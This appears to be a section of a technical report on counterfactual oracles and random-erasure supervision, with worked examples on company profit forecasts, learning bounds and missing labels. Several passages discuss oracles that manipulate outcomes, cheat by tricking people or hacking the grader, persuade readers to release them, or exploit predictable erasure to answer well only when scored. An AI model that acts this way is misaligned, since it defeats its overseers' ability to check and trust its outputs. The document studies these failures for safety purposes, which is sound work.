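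Boeken and colleagues solve the problem by making the forecast conditional. The forecaster says what will happen with distancing and what will happen without it. Publication may change the government's decision, but it doesn't make either statement false. Boeken and colleagues call a target with this property forecast-invariant, and they prove that if the forecaster knows only which variables influence which, no other property guarantees a correct forecast. Armstrong's independence condition makes the company's profit given erasure forecast-invariant too.

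People can read every conditional forecast, which is an advantage over erasure. However, the forecaster must identify every route by which the forecast affects the outcome. A company's profit, for example, may depend on thousands of separate decisions by investors and customers.

They are also harder to reward. Boeken and colleagues show that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail to produce correct forecasts even when the target is forecast-invariant. For example, suppose the true chance of many infections is 90% without distancing and 50% with it. If the forecaster reports this honestly, the government imposes distancing, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the chance with distancing is 95%, the government does nothing, so nobody tests the false figure and the expected squared error falls to 0.09. A counterfactual oracle can't gain this way as long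 as the erasure draw is random, because its answer doesn't influence the draw.

### Why the four forecasts for the company differ

A retrained mixture predictor adjusts to past outcomes without allowing for its own effect on the next one. A more capable predictor could take that effect into account and choose the forecast with the lowest expected squared error:

ε(*b* − *o*)² + (1 − ε)(0.7*b* − 0.4*o*)²

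The lowest point is at

*o* = *b*(0.28 + 0.72ε) / (0.16 + 0.84ε)

For *b* = 6 and ε = 0.1, this is 8.66. The company example therefore has four different forecasts, each of which is right by its own standard:

| Forecast | What it achieves | Unread profit minus forecast | Read profit minus forecast | Expected squared error at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Correct if nobody reads it | 0 | +1.8 | 2.92 |
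| 8.66 | Lowest expected squared error | −2.66 | +0.74 | 1.20 |
| 9.52 | Correct on average | −3.52 | +0.39 | 1.38 |
| 10.5 | Correct if people read it | −4.5 | 0 | 2.03 |

The forecast of 8.66 is lower than 9.52 because the predictor accounts for its own influence on profit. If it lowers its forecast by 1, it gets 1 closer to the profit in erased episodes. In read episodes, the lower forecast also reduces the profit by 0.6, so the error grows by only 0.4. The predictor therefore gives extra weight to erased episodes, even though they are rare.

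As a result, its forecast is too low even as an average. After a forecast of 8.66, the average profit is 9.05. Anyone who checked the forecasts against the accounts would find them about 0.4 too low on average. Retraining the predictor to allow for its own influence would not correct this.

The two mixture forecasts also depend on how often the operators erase answers:

| Probability of erasure, ε | Counterfactual forecast | Lowest squared error | Retrained until stable |
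|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 10.23 | 10.39 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 8.66 | 9.52 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 7.22 | 8.17 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6.62 | 7.29 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 6.08 | 6.19 |

As ε approaches 0, people read almost every forecast, and both mixtures approach the self-confirming value of 10.5. As ε approaches 1, people read almost none of the forecasts, and both mixtures approach 6. The counterfactual forecast stays at 6 for every ε above zero. At exactly zero, there are no erased episodes to learn from, so neither the reward nor the record determines what the forecast should be.

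Operators therefore can't get a counterfactual forecast from a mixture predictor by erasing only a few answers. They would have to erase about 95% of all answers to bring the retrained forecast within 0.1 of the unread profit. If they marked each erasure, they could publish 99 of every 100 forecasts and still get a forecast of 6.

As ε falls from 1 to 0, the mixture forecasts cover the range from 6 to 10.5. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* derives the same range differently. For questions about probabilities, the paper proves that its oracle should report the interval from the no-information baseline to the self-fulfilling value that repeated questioning would reach from that baseline. This holds if higher forecasts never lower the outcome, the reaction has no sudden jumps, and announcing a range never provokes a reaction outside the reactions to its individual values.

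For the company, that interval runs from 6 to 10.5. If investors believe a number in that range, the profit will also fall within it, but the interval doesn't determine what the profit will be for a particular number.

### Recovering the unread profit from two mixtures

Even if the record has no erasure marks, the operators can recover the unread profit by comparing two erasure rates. Suppose they always publish a forecast of 10, except when they erase it, and ask the predictor for the average profit under this policy. If people read the 10, the company earns 4.2 + 6 = 10.2. With *U* for the unread profit and *R* for the read profit, the two averages are

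at ε = 0.1: 0.1*U* + 0.9*R* = 9.78

at ε = 0.3: 0.3*U* + 0.7*R* = 8.94

Subtracting the lower equation from the upper one gives 0.2(*R* − *U*) = 0.84, so publication raises the profit by 4.2. Substituting this back gives *R* = 10.2 and *U* = 6.

The operators must choose the published figure themselves and keep it fixed. The predictor's report then has no influence on the profit, so a proper scoring rule works as usual. Even a predictor that allows for its own influence reports the true average. If the operators published each predictor's forecast instead, the retrained forecasts would be 9.52 and 8.17. The same two equations would give an unread profit of 3.45, because people would react to a different number in each case.

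Varying the published figure instead of the erasure rate doesn't work either. At ε = 0.1, the average profit is 4.38 + 0.54*o* for every published figure *o*. These data fit an unread profit of 6 if the company earns 4.2 after a published forecast of zero, but they fit an unread profit of 4.38 equally well if it earns 4.38 after that forecast. Results from more published figures would fall on the same line, so they couldn't distinguish between the two.

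The calculation also assumes that people react to a forecast of 10 in the same way at both erasure rates. But investors, for example, might pay less attention to a forecast that often fails to appear. If the profit after reading the 10 were 9.9 instead of 10.2 at the higher rate, the average would be 8.73, and the equations would give an unread profit of about 5.06. The 0.3 change in profit would cause an error about three times as large.

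Errors in the averages grow in a similar way. For these two rates, the solution is

*U* = 4.5 × (average at ε = 0.3) − 3.5 × (average at ε = 0.1)

so an error of 0.1 in the average at ε = 0.3 shifts the result by 0.45. With erasure rates of 1% and 2%, the multipliers are 99 and 98. Operators who want to publish nearly all their forecasts would need extremely accurate averages, whereas a record with marks would show the unread profit directly.

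### The gap between two forecasts as a measure of manipulation

Armstrong also suggests using the erasure mark to indicate how far a forecast could be manipulating the outcome. The operators ask the same predictor for one forecast with the mark and one without it, then compare the two. If the predictor takes a missing mark to mean that people will read its answer, its forecasts for the company are 6 with the mark and 10.5 without it, a difference of 4.5.

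If the unmarked forecast is a mixture, the gap also depends on ε. It is 3.52 at ε = 0.1 and 0.19 at ε = 0.9, although investors follow the same rule in both cases. For a retrained predictor, dividing the gap by the share of forecasts that people read corrects for this. At ε = 0.1, this gives 3.52/0.9 = 3.91, which is how much the company gains if people read a forecast of 9.52.

Even then, the gap applies to one particular forecast. Publishing 6 raises the profit by only 1.8, so a gap of 4.5 overstates the influence of operators who publish only counterfactual forecasts. Publication can also leave the profit unchanged even though investors and consumers react to it, because the effects of their reactions can cancel out. If the operators publish a forecast of 3, the company earns 4.2 + 1.8 = 6, which is what it would have earned if nobody had read anything.

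The gap measures influence, which isn't always manipulation. A useful warning, for example, produces a gap by helping people prevent the harm. The gap also measures influence only on the quantity the oracle was asked to predict. If a profit forecast included text that persuaded a reader to release the oracle but left the profit unchanged, the gap would be zero. This is probably why Armstrong writes only that the gap shows a prediction to be "potentially manipulative".

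*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on performative prediction, describes a related concept, performative power, which it credits to Hardt and colleagues. A firm with high performative power can use predictions to steer whole populations towards outcomes that are more profitable for it. Armstrong's gap is a much narrower concept, because it compares two forecasts of one outcome.

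### Four designs in one simulation

Armstrong also compared four simplified oracles in a simulation with a more complicated reaction rule. Each oracle forecasts a number *x* between −5 and 5, and its loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the observation that follows. The observation varies randomly around an average that depends on the published forecast:

- For forecasts up to −1, the average is 2*x* + 2.
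- For forecasts between −1 and 1, it is *x* + 1.
- For forecasts above 1, it follows a downward-curving parabola.

Two forecasts, −2 and 4, each equal the average observation that follows them. Repeated adjustment moves away from −2, because a forecast 0.1 above it leads to an average observation 0.2 above it. Near 4, the average observation changes less with the forecast, so adjustment converges to 4.

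The observations also become noisier as the forecast rises. They have no noise below −2.5, a standard deviation of 1 between −2.5 and 1, and a standard deviation equal to the forecast above 1. The forecast of −2 therefore has an expected loss of 1, and the forecast of 4 has an expected loss of 16. The lowest loss an oracle can get without cheating is 0.25, at −2.5, which isn't a self-confirming forecast. Armstrong also added a tiny region around 2.5 with almost perfect accuracy to represent cheating, such as tricking a person or hacking the system.

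| Design | How it picks a forecast | Where it ends up | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deluded | Averages all past observations | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in 30.7% | 16 at 4, 9 at −5 |
| Low-bandwidth | Tries the 11 whole numbers, then keeps the best | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in 49.7% | 1 |
| High-bandwidth | Tries 101 values in steps of 0.1, then keeps the best | 2.5 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | Averages past observations from erased turns | 1 | 0, leaving out noise |

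The deluded oracle does not account for its own influence. Armstrong ran it 1,000 times for 10,000 steps each. Its loss was lower early on than after it had settled, so more data made its forecasts worse. In the runs that ended at −5, only the limit on permitted forecasts kept the forecast from going lower.

The low-bandwidth oracle can't give the cheating answer, 2.5, because it isn't on its list. It chooses between −2 and −3 almost at random, because both have a loss of 1. At −2 the forecast is right on average but the observations are noisy, while at −3 the observation is always −4. The high-bandwidth oracle finds the honest minimum at −2.5, but it also finds the cheating answer and gives it from then on.

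Restricting the list of allowed answers can sometimes make an ordinary oracle's answer match the counterfactual one. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle says anything. Suppose an oracle may forecast only 0, 6 or 20 for the company with *b* = 6. If people read the forecast, the squared errors are 17.64, 3.24 and 14.44, so 6 is still the best answer. If the list also included 10, the best answer would be 10, with a squared error of 0.04.

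The counterfactual oracle in the simulation uses the same averaging method as the deluded one, but learns only from erased turns. Erasure happens in one turn out of ten and replaces the oracle's forecast with a published 0. The average observation after a 0 is 1, so the oracle's estimate quickly settles at 1. It gains nothing from the cheating answer of 2.5, which has no effect when erased. If the same oracle averaged all its observations, it could settle at the mixture forecast of 3.82, close to the deluded oracle's 4.

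Armstrong gives the counterfactual oracle a loss of zero, which leaves out the noise included in the other losses. The observations after a published 0 have a variance of 1, so the comparable loss is 1, the same as the low-bandwidth oracle's. If people read the forecast of 1, the average observation is 2 and the expected squared error is also 2.

The simulation shows how each method responds to a rule that Armstrong chose, including a cheating answer that he placed by hand, so it can't show how often real systems would find such answers. In the simulation, the counterfactual forecast depends on what people see in place of an erased answer. If the operators published a 3 instead of a 0 after each erasure, the oracle would forecast 4.33 instead of 1.

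## Recovering the missing outcomes from a random sample

Operators want to know every company's unread profit, but they can observe it only in erased episodes. In statistical terms, the read episodes are data with missing labels, because their records contain the question and the oracle's answer but not the unread profit needed to check that answer.

The profits recorded in read episodes can't replace the missing outcomes, because reading a forecast can change the profit. Suppose an oracle forecasts profits for 10,000 companies whose unread profits average 6, with a standard deviation of 2. The oracle forecasts 6 for all of them, and with ε = 0.01, people read about 9,900 of the forecasts. By the reaction rule, the companies in those episodes earn 7.8 on average. The standard error of that average, which is its typical sampling error, is only 0.014, but the average is 1.8 above the unread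 average that the oracle is meant to predict. The 100 or so erased episodes give a less precise estimate of the unread average, but one without this bias.

### Why the erased episodes are a fair sample

The draw doesn't depend on the company, so a strong company is as likely to be in the erased group as a weak one. If *F* is the profit a company would make if the answer went unread, then E(*F* | E) = E(*F*), and the average of *F* over erased episodes estimates its average over all episodes.

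The same fact gives an estimate that has a value in every episode. It counts each erased profit 1/ε times and each read episode as zero:

*I*ᴇ · *F*/ε

Its expected value is ε · E(*F*)/ε + (1 − ε) · 0 = E(*F*). With ε = 0.01, a profit of 6 in an episode where the answer goes unread counts as 600, because that episode stands in for 99 others as well as itself.

A person who chose which answers to erase could bias the sample. Suppose a company earns 5 in a weak year and 9 in a strong one, and the probability of a weak year is 3/4. The operators privately know which kind of year is coming, and they erase 2% of forecasts in weak years but only 1% in strong ones. The average profit in erased episodes is then 5.57, and the oracle learns to forecast that instead of the overall average of 6. Schulte and Poupart describe a similar problem in driving. A system that learns from a human driver's demonstrations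 can misjudge the effect of accelerating if the driver was also watching the tail light of the car in front and the system can't see that light.

Operators can correct the estimate if they recorded each episode's erasure rate. They divide each erased profit by its own rate, 0.02 or 0.01, which restores the average to 3/4 × 5 + 1/4 × 9 = 6. Without those records, they can't tell how far off the estimate is.

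### What a hundred labels are worth

With ε = 0.01, 10,000 episodes yield about 100 labels. If profits in episodes with unread answers have a standard deviation of 2, the average of 100 labels has a standard error of 2/√100 = 0.2. Halving that error takes four times as many episodes.

| Probability of erasure, ε | Labels from 10,000 episodes | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.03 |
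| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.63 |

These figures assume that the operators divide the total erased profits by the actual number of erasures. If they instead average *I*ᴇ · *F*/ε over all 10,000 episodes, they divide that total by the expected number, 100. The actual number typically differs from 100 by about 10, which shifts the estimate by about 10%, or 0.6. This raises the standard error from 0.2 to 0.63, although both methods use the same labels.

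Information about the read companies can reduce the error. Suppose a formula based on size and industry predicts unread profits with a typical error of 1. The operators can average its predictions over all 10,000 companies and subtract its mean error in the 100 erased episodes. The standard error falls to about 0.1, which would take 400 labels without the formula.

### Counterfactual oversight

Paul Christiano proposed a similar scheme for supervising autonomous systems. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, a system that needs human feedback first flips a coin with a small probability of heads, such as 0.001%. If the coin lands heads, a person reviews the case. Either way, the system acts on its prediction of what the person would say if the coin landed heads. The idea is at least as old as the counterfactual oracle. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016), a page of research grants,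 lists $50,000 for a project called "Counterfactual Human Oversight".

Christiano's scheme and the counterfactual oracle both predict a rare case every time and learn from the few occasions when it happens. The rare case is that a person looks in Christiano's scheme and that nobody looks in the oracle's. Christiano explains that the coin matters because a predictor that can't foresee the toss doesn't need to reason about an imaginary world. Predicting what the person would have said becomes an ordinary conditional prediction of what the person will say if the coin lands heads.

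The scheme lets one person supervise many machines and spend hours on a decision that a machine made in seconds. However, labels are very scarce, since reviewing 0.001% of a million decisions produces only about ten. Christiano expects an advanced system to make up for this with other evidence about people. For instance, someone who hears a request to be careful with some boxes can predict an objection to dropping them, even if they have never seen anyone object to that. He expects that weaker systems may need regular reviews, though many similar systems could share them.

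*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, also by Christiano, connects the scheme to ordinary machine learning. Developers usually collect labelled examples, train a system on them and then deploy it. The system can later fail because the world has changed, or because it learned a pattern that held only in the training examples. Christiano proposes continuing to train the system during deployment on a random subset of the real cases, chosen only after the system has answered.

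Wei Dai applies this description to Armstrong's oracle in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. "Erasure" then means that the current episode has become a training example. The oracle learns continually by comparing its answers with labels. People can read the question, but nothing that produces a label may depend on the oracle's answer. For example, a team could research a company's prospects to help produce the label, as long as it never saw the oracle's forecast.

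### What an unpredictable draw guarantees

Christiano's argument for late selection is short. The system chooses its answer from the question, its past experience and perhaps some randomness of its own. If the draw is independent of all these, then for any kind of bad answer

P(bad answer | erased) = P(bad answer | read) = P(bad answer)

A system that can't predict which forecasts will be erased therefore can't give good answers in training and bad ones to its readers. If 2% of erased forecasts are far off, the operators can expect about 2% of the published ones to be equally far from the profit that would have been made had no one read them.

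The guarantee concerns how often bad answers occur, and it may take effect only after people have read many of them. Suppose an oracle starts giving only bad answers. With ε = 0.01, people read an average of (1 − ε)/ε = 99 of them before the draw erases one, and there is a 37% chance that they read all of the first 100. The erased answer can't be scored until its label arrives. If the oracle makes 10,000 forecasts a year and companies report their profits a year later, people will read about 9,900 more before the first low score arrives.

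Rare disasters are even harder to detect. If 100 erased answers contain no disaster, the operators can be 95% confident only that fewer than 3% of answers are disastrous. There could still be about 290 disasters among the 9,900 published answers. If exactly one of the 10,000 answers is disastrous, the sample has a 1% chance of including it.

Most guarantees in learning theory share this weakness. Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) that these guarantees usually assume the learner can recover from every mistake, and that they rely on it trying essentially every behaviour. The paper instead treats each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiplies the payoffs. If 99 rounds have a payoff of 1 and one has a payoff of 0, the average is 0.99 but the product is 0.

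The guarantee fails if the system can predict which answers will be erased. If the operators erase every hundredth answer, for example, a system that noticed the pattern could answer those questions accurately, give any answer at all to the rest, and still have a perfect training record. The guarantee also fails in part if the system can only sometimes tell. If some detail of the question reveals in half the episodes that people will read the answer, none of those episodes will appear in the training data. Christiano doubts that researchers would ever need a cryptographically secure random number generator for this, but he includes one in the idealised design because he wants a solution that holds up in extreme cases.

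### Following the best expert with few labels

An oracle must learn a rule that turns each question into a forecast, so an average over companies isn't enough. Learning theorists study a version of this problem called prediction with expert advice. *N* experts, which may be formulas or rival models, each make a forecast, and the learner follows one. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert.

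Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction*, analyse a learner that can observe only *m* of *n* outcomes. The textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, gives a method that needs only a biased coin:

1. Give every expert a weight of 1 at the start. In each round, follow an expert chosen at random in proportion to the weights.
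2. Observe the outcome with probability ε = *m*/*n*.
3. If the outcome is observed, multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η · loss/ε), where η sets the speed of learning. Otherwise, leave the weights alone.

Dividing the loss by ε is the same correction as in *I*ᴇ · *F*/ε, and it makes the estimated loss of every expert right on average. By tracking the sum of the weights, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that if each loss lies between 0 and 1, the expected regret is at most

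*n*η/(2ε) + (ln *N*)/η

Fast learning increases the first term, because the learner reacts to noise, while slow learning increases the second. The best choice of η balances them and gives

expected regret ≤ *n*√(2 ln *N* / *m*)

With 10 experts, 10,000 episodes and 100 labels, the bound is 0.21 per episode. It would be 0.021 if the learner saw every outcome, so cutting the labels by a factor of 100 makes the bound ten times weaker.

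For the counterfactual oracle, erasure corresponds to the coin flip, and the outcome is the profit a company would make if nobody read the forecast. The bound then covers all 10,000 episodes, including those where the forecast is read and that profit never occurs. It holds even if the companies differ from one another and outcomes depend on earlier forecasts and draws. However, each label must arrive before the next forecast, which an annual profit doesn't. The bound also compares the oracle only with its own experts, so the oracle can forecast badly if they all do.

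No method could do much better in the worst case. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that, with two experts, any learner limited to *m* labels has an expected regret of at least 0.14*n*/√*m* on some sequence of outcomes. This lower bound shrinks at the same rate as the upper bound, although at 100 labels the upper bound is still eight times larger.

Expected regret is an average, so the regret in a particular run can be higher. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give a second bound that holds with a chosen probability. For 10 experts, 100 labels and a probability of 95%, the bound is 1.85 per episode, which guarantees nothing because the loss in an episode can't exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 34,000 labels, or 3.4 million episodes at ε = 0.01.

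Operators could erase fewer answers as time went on. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that the average regret can fall to zero even if the number of labels grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds.

They could also choose more carefully when to ask for a label. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) gives a method for yes-or-no questions that collects labels mainly when the experts disagree. If a weighted share *x* of the experts answers yes, the learner asks for a label with probability about 4*x*(1 − *x*). This probability is 1 when the experts split evenly and 0.04 when 99% agree. If one expert is clearly better than the others, the number of labels for *n* questions grows roughly with √*n* instead of *n*, and the learner keeps its worst-case guarantee.

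For a counterfactual oracle, saving labels this way would weaken the protection that Christiano describes. A system that knew how much its experts agreed would also know when erasure was unlikely, and could give its bad answers only in those episodes. A constant ε requires more labels but keeps erasure equally likely in every episode.

### A bound for Bayes mixtures

A Bayes mixture weights its hypotheses by how well each has predicted so far. If one of them is true, the mixture has a stronger guarantee than the expert method. This report derives the version for random erasures from the definition of a Bayes mixture, not from a published theorem.

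Suppose each hypothesis gives a probability for every possible unread profit, and the true hypothesis starts with weight *w*. After an erased episode, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the observed profit, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Episodes in which the answer is read don't change the weights. *P*(*F*) is the probability that the true hypothesis gives to the profit *F*, and *M*(*F*) is the mixture's probability. The divergence *D* in an episode is the expected value of ln(*P*(*F*)/*M*(*F*)) when *F* is drawn from *P*. It is zero if *P* and *M* are identical and positive otherwise.

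The probability that the mixture gives to the whole series of erased profits is a weighted sum over the hypotheses. One term in that sum is *w* times the probability under the true hypothesis, and no term is negative. The mixture's probability for the series is therefore at least *w* times the true one. Taking logarithms gives, for any series of profits,

sum over erased episodes of ln(*P*(*F*)/*M*(*F*)) ≤ ln(1/*w*)

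The draw is independent of the mixture's current weights and of the unread profit. An episode therefore contributes ε · E(*D*) to the expected value of the left-hand side, whether people end up reading its forecast or not. Adding up all the episodes and dividing by ε gives

total expected divergence over all episodes ≤ ln(1/*w*)/ε

With *w* = 1/1,000 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 6.91/0.01 = 691 however many episodes follow, while the expert bound grows with √*n* at a fixed ε. The factor 1/ε appears because the weights don't change between erasures, so the oracle can repeat an error about a hundred times before it learns anything.

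For yes-or-no questions, the squared error in a probability is at most half the divergence, so the squared errors add up to at most 345 on average. This bound allows the oracle's probability to be wrong by 0.5 or more in up to about 1,380 episodes, which could occur at any time.

The derivation assumes that the mixture includes the true hypothesis and that, as with the expert bound, each label arrives before the next forecast. The bound also does not rule out a hostile hypothesis that predicts well until an important question comes up.

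Both bounds depend only on the logarithm of the number of hypotheses or experts, if they start with equal weights. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano explains that this is typical of prediction, because a single outcome shows how well every predictor would have done, including those the learner didn't follow. If a learner has to try each option to find out how good it is, its regret usually grows in proportion to the number of options. Erasure keeps the oracle in the favourable case, because the profit that follows an unread prediction can be used to test every hypothesis at once. If a prediction of 6 is published and affects the profit, that profit doesn't directly show what would have followed a prediction of 10.

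Christiano also describes how a predictor could meet such a guarantee and still be useless. Suppose it beats every expert by 0.01 on each of 10,000 trivial questions. Its lead is then 100, so it could answer 100 important questions completely wrong without its total score falling below any expert's. He suggests also comparing the predictor with simple modifications of itself, such as a person who consults it but relies on human judgment for important decisions, though he calls this approach unsatisfying.

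### Questions that never resolve

A random draw still gives a biased sample if some erased questions never get an answer. A company that goes bankrupt may not publish its accounts, and a researcher whose treatment fails may not report the result.

Suppose the oracle estimates the chance that a project will succeed, and the true rate is 50%, but people report 80% of successes and only 40% of failures. Among 100 questions whose answers were erased, the scoring machine then receives 40 successes and 20 failures, a success rate of 67%. A proper scoring rule rewards the oracle for answering 67%, because it now scores best by predicting the expected outcome given that its answer was erased and the result was reported. More episodes would make this estimate more precise without removing the bias.

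If the operators know the two reporting rates, they can weight each result by the inverse of its rate:

successes: 40/0.8 = 50

failures: 20/0.4 = 50

The estimate returns to 50%. In the single-episode formula, the divisor ε becomes ε times the probability that somebody reports an outcome of that kind, and episodes without a report count as zero.

The operators can't work out those rates from the reported results. The same 40 successes and 20 failures would appear if the true success rate were 67% and people reported 60% of successes and 60% of failures. Without further information, the operators know only that between 40 and 80 of the 100 projects succeeded, depending on how the 40 unreported projects turned out.

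The operators can estimate the missing outcomes by investigating a random half of the unreported cases. In this example, 10 of the 40 unreported cases are successes and 30 are failures, so the operators would find about 5 successes and 15 failures. Counting each of these cases twice brings the estimated totals to 40 + 10 = 50 successes and 20 + 30 = 50 failures. Investigating whichever cases are easiest to trace could reintroduce the bias.

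The problem is milder if reporting depends only on information in the question. If small companies report less often than large ones, but profits don't otherwise affect whether a company reports, the oracle still learns the right forecast for companies of each size.

### Hidden rewards and estimates after the fact

The monitored Markov decision process is a general model of missing feedback in reinforcement learning. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent moves between states by choosing actions and sees a reward after each one. The monitored version adds a monitor that can hide the reward. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) assume that the monitor is truthful, meaning that it shows either the true reward or no number.

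As noted earlier, the formal design and the experiment with 26 companies treat the oracle's read episodes differently. The formal design gives zero reward in those episodes, while the experiment gave no feedback. Only the experiment matches a truthful monitor that hides the accuracy score, because a monitor that replaced the score with zero would give the learner a false number.

A monitored problem is solvable if the agent can keep observing every reward under some circumstances. The counterfactual oracle meets this condition as long as every question resolves, because each answer has a probability ε of being scored. For unsolvable problems, Kazemipour and colleagues have the agent assume the worst about rewards it can never observe. In their illustration, the agent can go up to find gold, right to find a snake, or left to an outcome it can never see. It chooses the gold, even though the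 left path might lead to something more valuable.

That rule helps an agent choose between actions, but it doesn't help an oracle with a question that never resolves. No forecast ever receives a score, so the worst case is the same for all of them.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove the first finite-sample bound for such problems, showing that the amount of experience needed grows only polynomially. Their algorithm also learned faster than earlier ones on more than four dozen benchmarks, partly because it seeks out situations where it can observe rewards. In some monitored problems, the agent can press a button to make rewards visible. A counterfactual oracle must never have such a button, because its guarantees depend on its having no influence over the draw.

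Another approach leaves the learning algorithm unchanged and analyses its records afterwards. *Post-Episodic Reinforcement Learning Inference* (Syrgkanis and Zhan, 2023) estimates what the average outcome would have been without any treatment, using data from an algorithm that kept changing how it assigned treatments. If publishing a forecast is the treatment, this estimate is the average profit had no forecast been read.

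Changing ε changes how noisy the weighted outcomes are. Suppose that *F* has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, and that the operators lower ε from 0.1 to 0.01 after the first year. The weighted value *I*ᴇ · *F*/ε then has a standard deviation of 19 in the first year and 63 afterwards. If the operators also set ε based on earlier results, the usual confidence intervals can be invalid. Syrgkanis and Zhan obtain valid intervals by giving less weight to noisier episodes. Their method requires a record of the probability with which the algorithm chose each treatment, and those choices must not depend on hidden factors that also affect the outcome.

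Syrgkanis and Zhan use the final outcome of every episode, which the oracle's scoring machine does not. They estimate the effect of the treatment and subtract it from the outcomes of treated episodes. For companies with an average unread profit of 6, publishing a forecast of 6 raises the average profit by 1.8, to 7.8, and subtracting 1.8 gives 6 again. However, the operators can learn the 1.8 only by comparing read episodes with erased ones. If they always publish the same forecast and know nothing else about the reaction, the subtraction returns the average of the erased episodes, and 9,900 read profits add no precision. The read profits help only under further assumptions, for instance that the effect is the same for groups of companies with different unread profits.

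### Why hindsight questions stay open

All these methods recover averages, so we can use them to answer what-if questions, such as what the profit will be if nobody reads the forecast. Even with unlimited data, we couldn't use them to answer hindsight questions, such as what one company's profit would have been if people hadn't read its forecast.

Take the company that earns 5 in a weak year, with probability 3/4, and 9 in a strong one. The oracle publishes a forecast of 6. Erased episodes show profits of 5 and 9 in a ratio of three to one, and read episodes show 7.1 and 9.9 in the same ratio. At least two accounts of the company fit these facts:

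| Unread profit | Read profit | Probability under the reaction rule | Probability under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 9 | 7.1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 9 | 9.9 | 1/4 | 0 |

Under the alternative, publicity raises profits in some weak years and attracts damaging competition in strong ones. Suppose people read the forecast and the company earns 9.9. If nobody had read it, the company would have earned 9 under the reaction rule but 5 under the alternative. An experiment that erased forecasts at random for a thousand years would produce the same records in both cases, because no episode can show the profit both with the forecast read and with it unread.

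Raghavan and Bareinboim, in *Counterfactual Realizability and Decision-Making* (2024), treat this as a basic limit on experiments: each unit, such as one company in one year, can go through a causal process only once. They also show that experiments can answer some questions about alternative worlds. For example, auditors can test whether a speeding-ticket system penalises cars for their colour by recolouring a car in the video without changing how fast it was driven. Operators could similarly show a forecast to investors but hide it from consumers to learn how much each group contributes to the reaction, though each company would still have only one profit that year.

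Some data leave less uncertainty. If 90% of years were strong and a profit of 9.9 followed 90% of published forecasts, then at least 80% of all years would have to combine the two. So after a profit of 9.9, the chance that the year was strong would be at least 8/9 under any account of the company.

Answering the question fully requires a causal model that specifies how the read and unread profits arise from the same background conditions. The reaction rule does this by calculating the read profit from the unread one. The erasure data can contradict such a rule if the averages don't fit, but they can't confirm how it pairs individual outcomes.

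The operators could also measure the background conditions. Suppose they record demand for the company's products before anyone reads the forecast, and in the erased episodes high demand always goes with a profit of 9 and low demand with a profit of 5. They can then use the demand in a read episode to infer what the company would have earned if no one had read the forecast. If demand only roughly predicts that profit, some uncertainty remains for each company, and more erasures won't remove it.

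## When one episode changes the world that another is scored on

An erasure hides only one answer. People may still read other answers about the same company, and those answers change the profit that the scoring machine records. The oracle then learns to predict a world affected by other forecasts. This can happen even if every draw is random, every grader is secure and no oracle is trying to influence anyone. The figures below for the company follow from its reaction rule, not from a published experiment.

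### Asking again after an erasure

Operators must not put the same question to a second oracle while an erased forecast awaits its score. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's explanation of this rule, E₁ is the event that the first oracle's answer is erased, and E₂ is the event that the second oracle's answer is erased. The operators want to know E(*F* | E₁, E₂), the expected profit if nobody reads either answer. But the first oracle's reward depends only on E₁, so its best answer is E(*F* | E₁), which allows for the chance that people read the second answer.

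Take the company that earns 6 if nobody reads a forecast, with ε = 0.1, and suppose that the operators consult the second oracle only after erasing the first answer. The second oracle earns reward only if both answers disappear, so it correctly forecasts 6. People read that forecast nine times out of ten, and the company then earns 7.8. The first oracle's best answer is therefore

0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 7.8 = 7.62

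The error grows if the operators keep asking until an answer is not erased. Somebody then always reads a forecast, so no erased episode is scored against the unread profit. If every oracle answers *o*, the profit is always 4.2 + 0.6*o*, and the only stable answer is the self-confirming forecast of 10.5. Erasing more answers would not help, because the operators would keep asking until they got one they could read.

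Armstrong took account of this in 2019 when he offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. In a sample entry in *Contest*, the post announcing the prize, a counterfactual oracle forecasts Google's share price a month ahead. If an erasure happens, the programmers don't ask any oracle the same question for a month.

### Two oracles at the same time

Two oracles that forecast the company's profit in parallel, each with its own draw, have a similar effect on each other. When the draw erases the first oracle's answer, people still read the second oracle's answer, *o*₂, with probability 0.9. The first oracle's best answer is

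*o*₁ = 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × (4.2 + 0.6*o*₂) = 4.38 + 0.54*o*₂

The same equation holds for the second oracle with the two answers swapped. Both equations hold only when each oracle answers 9.52, the same forecast that a retrained mixture predictor gives at ε = 0.1. If both oracles start at 6 and learn from their erased episodes in rounds, they approach 9.52 in the same steps as that predictor.

A mixture predictor that accounted for its own influence would lower its forecast to 8.66. These oracles have no reason to do that, because neither oracle's answer affects the profit it is scored on. A more capable oracle would only reach 9.52 sooner.

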